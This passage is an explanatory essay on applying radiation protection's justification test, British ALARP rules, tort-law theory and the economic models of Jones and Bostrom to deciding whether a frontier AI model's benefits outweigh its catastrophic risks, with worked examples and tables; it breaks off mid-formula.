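# Weighing the benefits of a general-purpose frontier AI model against its risks

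## What a justification test is and what it would ask of an AI model

A justification test checks whether an activity as a whole does more good than harm. The test comes before any discussion of safety equipment, so a government applying it to nuclear power decides whether the country should have reactors before discussing how thick the shielding should be. For the most capable general-purpose AI models, the question is whether the benefits of training such a model and offering it to the public outweigh the harm it may do, including catastrophic harm.

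Radiation protection has the most developed version of the test. It was written by the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928 whose recommendations underlie nearly all national and international rules on radiation. As a precaution, ICRP assumes that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. More shielding therefore lowers the risk but never removes it, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth bearing.

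### From "net benefit" to "more good than harm"

In *Principle of Justification*, slides for a 2023 ICRP workshop, Ban traces the idea behind the rule to recommendations the commission adopted in 1958, before the rule existed. The commission admitted then that nobody could yet properly balance risks and benefits, because that would take better numbers on both. It left the final decision to each country, as long as activities in one country did not affect the others.

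ICRP's *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1977), or Publication 26, introduced the rule, ruling out any new practice "unless its introduction produces a positive net benefit." A practice is the whole activity being judged. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issues the international safety standards for nuclear and radiation work. Its guide to applying the test, *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014), explains that a practice, in the broadest sense, covers everything from making a radiation source to disposing of it, including transport, waste and foreseeable accidents. For AI, the practice would be training and offering a model, not any one safety measure within that activity.

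In a later report on cost-benefit analysis, ICRP (1983) put the net benefit into algebra:

B = V − (P + X + Y)

The net benefit of introducing a practice (B) is its gross benefit (V) minus the production costs apart from protection (P), the cost of protection (X), and the cost of the harm expected at that level of protection (Y). A practice passes if B is greater than zero. The expected harm is the sum of the probabilities of each ill effect, each multiplied by a weight for the effect's severity. Y in effect puts a price on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, and ICRP acknowledged that the choice of price rests on a value judgement by the decision maker.

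The current wording dates from 2007, when ICRP issued Publication 103. Under it, any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation, or their risk of exposure, "should do more good than harm." As before, a new activity must bring enough net benefit, to the people exposed or to society, to offset the damage from its radiation. The 1977 wording covered the adoption of new practices, while countermeasures against an existing exposure were judged separately, by weighing the harm they did against the exposure they prevented. The 2007 wording extends the same rule to those countermeasures and to emergencies.

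A measure that reduces radiation can still fail the justification test. Ban notes that after the Fukushima accident, protective measures kept radiation doses low, but the health of elderly people deteriorated after the evacuation. By the same reasoning, withdrawing an AI model that people had come to depend on would need justifying just as much as releasing it.

Justification is one of ICRP's three principles, and it determines whether a practice should go ahead at all. A practice that passes must also satisfy the other two, optimization and dose limits. Optimization keeps the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. Gross disproportion is a related rule, under which an operator must adopt a safeguard unless its cost far exceeds the risk it removes. Dose limits cap the total that any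 one person may receive from regulated sources, with an exception for patients. ICRP explained in 1977 that it set limits because balancing costs against benefits does not always protect the individual, and that limits are necessary where some people gain and others bear the harm.

### Who does the weighing

The IAEA wrote its guide for hard cases, above all proposals to X-ray people for non-medical reasons, such as airport screening. First, the organization that wants the practice, or its industry, prepares an assessment of benefits and harms. The regulator reviews the assessment, consults an advisory body that reflects a range of interests, and gives reasons for its decision. The government decides instead on matters of national policy, such as a nuclear power programme. Approval applies to a type of practice, and each operator still needs its own authorization or exemption. *Application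 of the principle of Justification* (Mayall, 2023) describes the British system, which is based on regulations from 2004 and includes a public register of justified practices.

IAEA acknowledges that a radiation regulator must be competent in assessing harm from radiation but is unlikely to have any special competence in judging benefits. Its decision may therefore reflect the personal views of the official who makes it, so IAEA's guide calls for wide consultation. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty judging benefits and more difficulty assessing harms, because AI has no equivalent of the decades of health records on atomic-bomb survivors that inform ICRP's estimates of cancer risk.

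Some practices fail the justification test without any weighing of benefits against risks. The international standards exclude radioactive toys and jewellery, along with X-raying people for art, for publicity or to catch thieves. Regulators can exclude these practices outright because each has one recognizable use. They cannot refuse a frontier model as frivolous because it writes birthday limericks, since the same model also debugs hospital software.

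By the time ICRP first formally stated the principle of justification, many uses of radiation were already widespread in medicine and industry, and IAEA notes that their justification was generally implicit. A test for AI models would likewise be introduced when earlier models were already in wide use.

### What ICRP has left open

ICRP is still working out how to apply the rule, which is nearly fifty years old. In 2022 it set up Task Group 124, chaired by Ban, to revisit the principle in the light of social and ethical values. The group's public page, ICRP's *Application of the Principle of Justification*, lists the basic questions it has to address. One is how to value benefits to health, the economy and society, and compare them with the harmful effects of radiation, including effects of exposures that may never happen. The commission admitted in 1958 that valuing benefits was difficult,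 and it is still working on the problem. Others are how a decision maker should balance individual rights against the common good, and who is responsible for the final decision.

*TG 124, Application of the Principle of Justification* (Salerno, 2024), a set of workshop slides by a radiologist who sits on the group, adds two disputes that also matter well outside radiation. One is whether alternatives really lie outside the scope of the test. In Publication 103, ICRP asked only that the net benefit be positive, and it placed the search for the best available alternative beyond the responsibility of radiation protection authorities. A practice can therefore pass even if something better exists. IAEA goes somewhat further and advises decision makers to consider methods that achieve the same end without radiation, although the existence of such a method is not in itself a reason to refuse a practice.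 The cost-benefit logic in ICRP's 1983 report is stricter still, since an option is preferred only if its net benefit exceeds that of the next best alternative.

Harm that may never occur is also difficult to weigh. A medical scan delivers a dose every time, whereas a reactor accident is only a possibility. In its 1990 recommendations, ICRP reasoned that to treat the two consistently, it would have to include the probability of the accident in its measure of harm. Salerno's slides still list whether that is practical as an open question. An AI catastrophe is also only a possibility, but unlike with reactor accidents, engineers have no past cases to study.

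AI policy can therefore borrow a clearly worded question from radiation protection and a tried procedure for putting it to people, but not a settled way to value benefits. By Salerno's account, most ICRP publications deal with optimization rather than justification. The IAEA's leaflet *Justification and optimization* acknowledges that "good" and "harm" are subjective and vary from one person to the next.

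### Why a frontier model fits the test badly

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, and it can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on request.

The first difficulty in applying a justification test to a frontier model is that the model has no specific objective beyond general usefulness. For an airport scanner, which does have one, the IAEA advises officials to judge competing methods by how well they achieve it. Users find a frontier model's uses, many of them after release, so any assessment the developer wrote beforehand would miss some of the benefits and harms.

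The model's benefits and harms also come from the same skills. A model that can find a security flaw for a hospital can find the same flaw for a criminal. Safeguards can block some requests, but they also block some legitimate users and don't remove the underlying skill. This makes a model's uses harder to approve or ban separately than those of radiation, which can be allowed in cancer clinics and banned in toys.

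Medicine is probably the closest thing radiation protection has to a general-purpose technology, and ICRP assesses its justification at three levels: the use of radiation in medicine generally, a defined procedure, and that procedure for a particular patient. As Salerno remarks, people mostly take the general level for granted and leave much of the work to clinical guidelines and the treating doctor. According to ICRP (2025), Task Group 124 was still exploring in October 2025 whether a similar scheme could work outside medicine. A scheme for AI could include separate judgements on the model, on a type of use such as tutoring or drug design, and on the single request. But most people who use a frontier model have no equivalent of a doctor to judge each use, so justification would depend far more on the general judgement than it does in medicine.

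Time is another difficulty. A developer may release a successor within months, and its rivals do the same. An application, an advisory panel, a consultation and a reasoned decision could easily take longer than that. ICRP allows a justified practice to be reviewed when new information or technology becomes available, but with frontier models that is more or less always the case.

The quick succession of models also makes it harder to define the baseline, which is what would happen without the model and is used to measure its benefits and harms. Officials can say fairly precisely how airport guards would search passengers without an X-ray scanner. But if a developer holds back a frontier model, many of its users will turn to the previous version or a competitor's product, so the benefits and harms that the new model adds may be modest. Both look enormous if the model is instead compared with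 a world that has no such systems. ICRP's wording does not specify which comparison to make.

No law yet appears to require a justification test for a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and SB 53, California's frontier AI statute of 2025, both deal with severe risks from such models, but neither, as enacted, requires a developer to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms. A company can do some of this weighing voluntarily, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, does in its risk-benefit determination.

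Anyone who wanted to impose the test would have to choose among four views of whether and how to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Some people would add up all the expected benefits and harms and compare the totals. Others would judge a model only by what it adds to the models and tools that people already have. Some hold that no amount of benefit can justify a catastrophic risk above a fixed limit, and some doubt that anyone can weigh benefits against harms in advance. They disagree about how large the benefits are, how to count applications that nobody has found yet, and how to compare a chance of catastrophe with benefits that go to other people.

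## Why judging the whole model differs from costing one safeguard

Most safety regulators assume that a mine or factory will operate and work out which precautions its owner has to pay for, without asking whether the activity itself is justified. Governments could regulate frontier models the same way. This method needs less information than a justification test, and engineers and courts have used it for decades. But it cannot show whether a developer should release a model, because it leaves out the model's benefits.

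### Weighing a safeguard against the risk it removes

In Britain the method goes back to the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Edwards died when the structure supporting a mine roadway gave way. The Board, which ran the country's coal mines, argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would cost too much. The decisive point was that only some roadways needed the work, so the Board had to assess which ones were dangerous.

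Asquith, one of the judges, said an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), from the pipeline industry body UKOPA, quotes a further passage of the judgment, which gives cost less weight as the risk grows.

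The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still works from that judgment. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to stop five employees bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Under HSE's rule, a company may have to pay more for a precaution than the reduction in risk is worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify.

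HSE has no formula for how far a safeguard's cost must exceed its benefit before a company can refuse it, so this is a matter of judgment. Its principles for cost-benefit analysis record rules of thumb that it put to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A measure could cost up to three times its benefit and still be required for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. For sites such as large chemical plants, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells HSE inspectors to divide a measure's cost per death prevented by the official value of preventing a death, then about £1 million. Where the risk is on the edge of being unacceptable, inspectors look for a ratio of at least ten before they let a company refuse the measure.

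### Why the benefits cancel out

To do the same calculation for an AI model, let V be the model's yearly benefits and L the cost of a catastrophe. The yearly probability of the catastrophe is p without the safeguard and q with it, and the safeguard costs C a year.

Net benefit without the safeguard: V − pL

Net benefit with the safeguard: V − C − qL

Gain from adding the safeguard: (p − q)L − C

V appears in the first two lines but cancels out of the third, so the safeguard is equally worthwhile whether V is $20 billion a year or zero. A disproportion factor, k, makes the rule stricter by requiring the developer to adopt the safeguard unless C exceeds k(p − q)L, but the rule still doesn't depend on V. In a justification test, by contrast, the regulator checks whether V − C − qL is greater than zero, and V is the biggest point open to dispute.

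Some safeguards do reduce the model's benefits. If a biology filter turns away honest researchers, their loss belongs in C. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a similar rule for power stations. Its October 2025 guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, counts the profit an operator loses while it shuts down to install a safety measure as part of the sacrifice. If the station was going to shut down anyway, only the profit lost during the extra time counts. The calculation therefore includes only the benefits lost because of the safeguard.

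This leaves out national defence, decarbonisation and "keeping the lights on", which ONR says it has neither the authority nor the capability to judge. The regulator is therefore setting aside the main reason for having a civil nuclear power station, which is to generate electricity.

### A worked example

Suppose a model adds $20 billion a year in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A safeguard costing $0.2 billion a year would halve the probability of the catastrophe. The table applies these invented figures to three starting probabilities of catastrophe.

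| Yearly risk before the safeguard | Expected harm before | Harm the safeguard removes | Harm that remains | Net benefit of the model with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $19.3bn |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10bn | $5bn | $5bn | $14.8bn |
| 1 in 100 | $100bn | $50bn | $50bn | −$30.2bn |

At 1 in 10,000, the safeguard is worth its cost and the model passes the justification test. The model would also pass without the safeguard, with a net benefit of $19 billion, but a developer who skipped the safeguard would break the safeguard rule.

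At a starting risk of 1 in 100, the safeguard removes $250 of expected harm for every dollar spent. Yet $50 billion of expected harm remains each year, against $20 billion of benefits. If no other safeguard were available, the developer could truthfully report that it had bought every precaution worth buying, and the model would still be expected to do more harm than good. A high starting risk increases both the return on the safeguard and the expected harm from the model.

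A regulator might try to defend the method by treating non-release as one more safeguard, and the most effective one available. In the middle row, the residual risk is 1 in 2,000 a year, or $5 billion of expected harm, and the model comfortably passes a net-benefit test. Holding it back would remove the $5 billion of harm but sacrifice about four times as much, $19.8 billion, which is the $20 billion of benefits less the $0.2 billion that the developer would no longer spend on the safeguard. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer could refuse to hold the model back only if the sacrifice exceeded $50 billion, so it would have to withhold a model that passes the net-benefit test.

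The factor of 10 causes the conflict. With a factor of 1, the developer would have to hold the model back only if the remaining harm exceeded the benefits, which is the same as the justification test. A factor of 10 in effect counts each dollar of benefit as ten cents. In this example, a net-benefit test would permit any residual risk below about 1 in 500 a year, while the stricter rule would permit only a risk below about 1 in 5,000. A model whose risk falls between those figures would pass the net-benefit test but fail the stricter rule.

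There are good reasons to give safety extra weight when the choice concerns a single precaution. Estimates of rare disasters are uncertain, and if a mine owner spends too much on roof supports, the mine still produces coal. If a regulator applies the same weighting to the whole activity and turns out to have been too cautious, society loses everything the activity would have produced. HSE itself doesn't seem to regard stopping work as an ordinary precaution. It accepts that some accidents will happen even when risks are as low as reasonably practicable, since only stopping the activity would remove the risk entirely. Someone could still defend a tenfold weighting against releasing AI models, perhaps because a catastrophe is worse than its price in dollars, but they would need a separate argument from the one for single precautions.

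The answer also depends on whose sacrifice counts. ONR excludes sacrifices outside the operator's own business. Suppose the developer keeps $4 billion of the $20 billion as profit and its users enjoy the rest. On ONR's approach, holding the model back would cost roughly $4 billion, less than the $5 billion of expected harm, so the developer would have to hold it back even if safety were given no extra weight. When HSE considers banning a product, it also counts consumers' loss of convenience and choice among the costs, as set out in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

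British regulators usually decide whether an activity's risk is acceptable separately from whether its operator has done enough to reduce it. The Health and Safety Executive's 2001 framework requires officials to consider banning an activity if its benefits cannot justify its risks, whatever precautions the operator has taken. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts that a risk can be unacceptable even when the operator has met its legal duty to reduce it. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, an applicant to launch a rocket must show that it has taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and the regulator must also determine whether the remaining risk to people outside the rocket is acceptable.

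Britain may soon drop the gross disproportion test. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, reported to the prime minister on how to speed up nuclear projects without compromising safety. The review recommends replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, according to the law firm Burges Salmon in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. The firm also quotes a judge in *Quantum v Baker* who called the existing test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The UK government has accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, and the target for completing them is the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. A proportionate test would narrow the gap between the two calculations in the middle row, but it would not help in the bottom row, where the safeguard is well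 worth its cost and the model fails.

### Why courts judge care and leave the activity alone

Economists have found the same gap in accident law. Under a negligence rule, people pay for the harm they cause only if they were careless, whereas under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how the two rules affect behaviour and pointed out that courts tend to leave out how much of a dangerous activity people engage in, or whether they engage in it at all.

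Shavell uses driving as an example. Let x be the care a driver takes and y the number of miles driven. The driver gets a benefit a(x, y), and each mile causes expected accident losses of l(x) to pedestrians. The best outcome for society maximizes a(x, y) − y·l(x). Under a negligence rule, a careful driver never pays for the accident losses. The driver therefore drives until another mile adds no enjoyment, and will drive on a whim even though the trip puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, the driver pays for accidents and so makes only the trips that are worth more than their expected harm.

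Businesses behave in much the same way. A taxi firm that takes due care has no accident costs to pass on, so its fares are too low and it carries too many passengers. This problem disappears when the victims are customers who understand the danger, because they treat it as part of the price, but it remains when the victims are strangers. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would probably harm many people who had never used it, and a developer liable only for carelessness would have little reason to count their losses when deciding whether to release the model.

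Shavell considered why courts don't include the level of activity in their standard of care. The likely reason is that they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, which takes far more knowledge than deciding whether somebody drove carefully. The exceptions are cases where the right level is easy to see, such as Shavell's example of people who move next door to an existing nuisance. A frontier model is a much harder case, because a court would need to know what all its users gained from it.

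Shavell extended the argument to anything else that courts leave out of the standard. One example is research into safety technology, which companies will underfund if courts judge them only on the precautions they took. That could easily happen with AI, because a court can check whether a developer installed the known safeguards much more easily than it can judge whether the developer should have invented better ones. In a footnote, Shavell credits the legal economist A. Mitchell Polinsky with the point that even if courts set the right output for each firm, too many firms might enter the industry, so somebody would have to judge the industry as a whole.

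American law does have one rule under which judges weigh an activity's value. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, helps courts decide which activities are "abnormally dangerous" and therefore subject to strict liability. A federal court in Virginia listed the section's six factors in *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp* (1991). Five concern the size of the risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, and whether it suits its location. The sixth, factor (f), is the extent to which the activity's "value to the community is outweighed by its dangerous attributes."

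A judge who applies factor (f) makes the comparison that Shavell thought courts would struggle with. But the result matters less than in a justification test, because the activity can continue either way. Quoting an earlier case, the Virginia court explained that a company may carry on an abnormally dangerous activity but must "pay its way by insuring the public against the injury it causes." If the judge is mistaken about the activity's value, the wrong party pays for the accidents. A regulator who made the same mistake in a justification test could block a valuable model or approve a ruinous one, which is one reason some people prefer liability to any advance assessment.

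Factor (f) also makes strict liability less likely the more valuable an activity is, even though operators of valuable activities can best afford to pay for their accidents. In practice, courts often avoid weighing value against danger. *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016), part of a legal handbook, reports that many courts decide the case on whether due care could have limited the risk, which brings them back to judging safeguards.

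The later Restatement (Third) reduces the list to two conditions: the activity must be dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues against the second condition in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. That condition would be awkward for AI, because a chatbot that people use every day at work and school could hardly count as uncommon, however dangerous it was.

### What an economist would spend on safeguards

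The Stanford economist Charles Jones has costed AI safeguards at the scale of a national economy. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and calculates how much of GDP to spend on lowering the chance that it kills everyone. His earlier paper, "The A.I. Dilemma", considers whether to develop it in the first place.

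In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as safety spending rises, and the danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to make the following as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives (not the benefit of an AI model), and β discounts V because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, another dollar on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

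Jones's rule of thumb is that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of the spending, times the risk, times the value of life measured in years of consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Jones assumes that the risk is 1% and that raising safety spending by 1% would cut it by 0.01% of its size, an effectiveness of 0.01. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so even these cautious figures support spending nearly 2% of GDP.

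The full calculation supports spending much more. As a baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction, of which money could remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These figures place no value on future generations. Giving weight to one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline result to 29.5%.

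For comparison, Jones points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of around 0.3%, though few people think that response was ideal. The weakest part of the estimate is probably how much spending reduces the risk of extinction from AI. Nobody has measured this, so Jones tries a very wide range of values.

Even if every figure were right, the result would not show that building the technology is justified. Jones treats people's income as given, so AI's benefits do not depend on safety spending. Faster growth would matter mainly by making survival more valuable, which would raise the safety budget. In the baseline case, safety spending lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, the remaining risk is equivalent to a loss of about $67,000 per person, not far below annual US GDP per head of around $85,000. Judging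 whether to build AI would require weighing that loss against AI's benefits.

Jones's results also show that the two calculations can move in opposite directions. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, instead of half, the best level of spending would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP, and the remaining risk would rise to 0.93%. Poor safeguards are therefore a reason to spend less on them but to be more doubtful about the whole activity. A small safety budget is no evidence that a model is safe, because the simulations that supported no spending include cases where the danger was tiny and cases where spending could do little to reduce it.

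### Information, irreversibility and overlapping safeguards

The developer has most of the information about safeguards. It knows what a filter costs and how often the filter fails, and it can test alternatives. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes using that expertise. The developer would write a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and an independent reviewer would check it. The burden of proof would be on the developer, much as it was on the Coal Board.

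The sample safety case requires the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths to be below 1 in 10 million. This target doesn't account for how useful the model is. To include the benefits, a regulator would need information from users and from the people whose work the model replaces, and permission to use that information. In HSE's example of a railway operator considering a new safety measure, HSE can judge whether the measure is worth its cost, but whether the money would do more good in the National Health Service is for the government to decide.

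Companies can usually correct a poor decision about a safeguard. British operators have to keep their precautions under review, so one that bought too little protection this year can buy more next year, unless an accident happens first. A release can be harder to undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, though this would disrupt the people who rely on it. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. Under HSE's framework, operators must take stricter precautions where harm would be irreversible, but the activity still goes ahead. A justification test also allows for waiting. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when its harms are irreversible.

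Safeguards also affect one another, so adding up separate assessments can give a badly wrong total. The model in the earlier example has a starting risk of 1 in 10,000 and $1 billion of expected harm. Assessed separately, two safeguards that each halve the risk would appear to remove $0.5 billion each, or all of the expected harm between them. If they work independently, together they remove $0.75 billion. If the same tricks defeat both, the second adds nothing. HSE therefore has companies assess combinations of measures as well as single ones, all against the same starting point.

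A safeguard can also create new risks. HSE warns that banning one solvent may lead companies to use a more hazardous one. Similarly, users turned away by a strict AI filter may move to a model with weaker protection. When a measure shifts danger onto other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefits, but only the part the company can control. A regulator judging the whole practice would also want to count the added risk outside the company's control.

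Safeguards can still change the result of a justification test. The IAEA notes in its leaflet that whether a practice is justified depends partly on how far an operator can improve protection. In the example with a starting risk of 1 in 100, the model fell $30.2 billion short of passing with one safeguard. Adding a second that worked independently and cost the same would reduce the shortfall to $5.4 billion, and with a third the model would pass by $6.9 billion. Before deciding whether to allow the model, a regulator would need to know whether those other two safeguards exist and whether they would fail together.

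## The view that all expected benefits and harms should be added up

The most literal way to apply a justification test is to follow ICRP's 1983 formula and approve a model if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Catastrophe counts as a very large harm but is weighed like any other. A large enough benefit can outweigh it, though even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a great deal of benefit.

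### The cost of saying no

The best argument for adding everything up is that regulators face the trade-off whether or not they calculate it. If they block a model, people go without whatever it would have brought them, including medicines and higher incomes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about advanced AI in general. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world that forgoes the technology is not safe. Some critics compare developing it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die during the operation, but the disease will be fatal without it.

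By Bostrom's figure, about 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a 1-in-1,300 chance of extinction also amounts to about 6 million expected deaths. The delay therefore saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,300, and loses lives on average if it lowers the risk by less. A regulator who orders the delay without doing this calculation is still assuming that the reduction is large enough.

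People who add up expected benefits and harms can favour anything from a ban to going ahead as fast as possible, depending on their figures. In this example, anyone who believed that a year's delay for safety research would lower the risk by one percentage point should favour the delay, because it would save 80 million lives in expectation.

### Extra income against a risk of extinction

Charles Jones, the economist who estimated the cost of AI safeguards, had already added up the expected benefits and harms of advanced AI as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). An economics journal published the paper the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

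In the simpler of the paper's two models, a society decides how many years, T, to run an AI that raises economic growth to a rate g of 10% a year. Each year of running it also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), while the chance that humanity has survived has fallen to e^(−δT). Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

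δ · v(c) < g

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for an average American, because standard estimates value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The left side of the inequality is the expected loss from one more year of AI, and the right side is the gain. If δ is 1%, the loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should switch the AI on. If δ is 2%, the loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should never switch it on.

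Growth then makes people more cautious, because a richer person has a more valuable life to lose. How soon society should stop depends on the utility function, a formula for how much satisfaction people get from consumption. Jones uses a standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

γ sets how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, and ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. When γ is above 1, satisfaction levels off and never exceeds ū, however rich people get.

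With a yearly extinction risk of 1% and γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period would be about one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ at 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years. A higher γ means stopping sooner because people who already have plenty gain less from another doubling of income, but would still lose their lives in an extinction.

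In Jones's second model, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI, and the AI may also help people live longer. Society should adopt it if the risk is below a cut-off:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

U is the total welfare of everyone, now and in the future. With today's population and consumption per person both set to 1,

U = ū / (ρ − b + m) + [1 / (1 − γ)] · [1 / (ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)]

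where m is the yearly death rate, b is the birth rate and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Jones sets m at 1% and ρ − b at 1%, and assumes that growth is 2% a year without AI and 10% with it.

Suppose γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which makes ū equal to 7. Welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325, without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or 341.7, with it. The cut-off is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day, the second term would vanish and welfare would be 350, but the cut-off would still be only 7.1%.

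Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than faster growth does. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare with AI is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or 458, and the cut-off rises to 29%. Putting growth back to 2% lowers the cut-off only to about 26%. Jones explains that deaths avoided and deaths risked are "in the same units", whereas extra consumption matters less and less as people get richer.

The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept in each of Jones's cases.

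| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Halving the death rate is a huge assumption, since it raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. The problem with the top row is that if γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1.

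Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, a lower discount rate raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because the sum includes future generations, who would also live longer. Part of this rise comes from holding the birth rate fixed, which makes the population grow faster forever. But Jones shows that even with the same number of births each year, a society that didn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50% to double life expectancy.

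### Extra years for people now alive

Bostrom leaves out future generations and income, and begins by counting only the years that people now alive can expect to live. The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07% a year, that gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

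(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

or whenever x is below 97.1%.

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the figure assumes that a successful launch immediately gives everyone a cure for ageing. If people gained only 20 years each, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%.

Two changes make the calculation more cautious. One is discounting, for people who care less about a year of life the further away it is. With death rates m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and a yearly discount rate d, the condition becomes

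x < 1 − (m₁ + d) / (m₀ + d)

At a discount rate of 3%, this is 1 − 0.0307/0.055, or about 44%. The other change is risk aversion, which Bostrom models by valuing a life of n years at n^(1−γ), up to a constant. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. This γ applies to years of life, whereas Jones's applies to consumption. The top row of the table gives Bostrom's own results, and the other rows follow from his formulas.

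| | Remaining life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | Remaining life expectancy rises to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| No discounting, risk-averse | 92.8% | 25.9% |
| 3% discounting | 44.2% | 15.2% |
| 3% discounting, risk-averse | 35.0% | 11.4% |

Discounting matters far more than risk aversion here, perhaps because the risk aversion is so mild. Bostrom remarks that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Someone with γ at 0.26 would also refuse the coin flip, but would accept a 40% chance of dying today for the same gain, which most people would probably refuse.

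A bigger problem arises from a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to stand for the share of humanity a launch is expected to kill, as well as the chance that it kills everyone. On that reading, the formula would justify killing 97% of people at once so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The total number of life-years would go up, but hardly anyone would agree to this. A defender could reply that the formula is meant for a gamble in which everyone faces the same odds. But then the total isn't the only thing that matters, and somebody has to check how a launch would distribute the deaths.

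#### When to launch

A society can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p and shrinks at a rate s each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. Without any change in the quality of life, the best delay is

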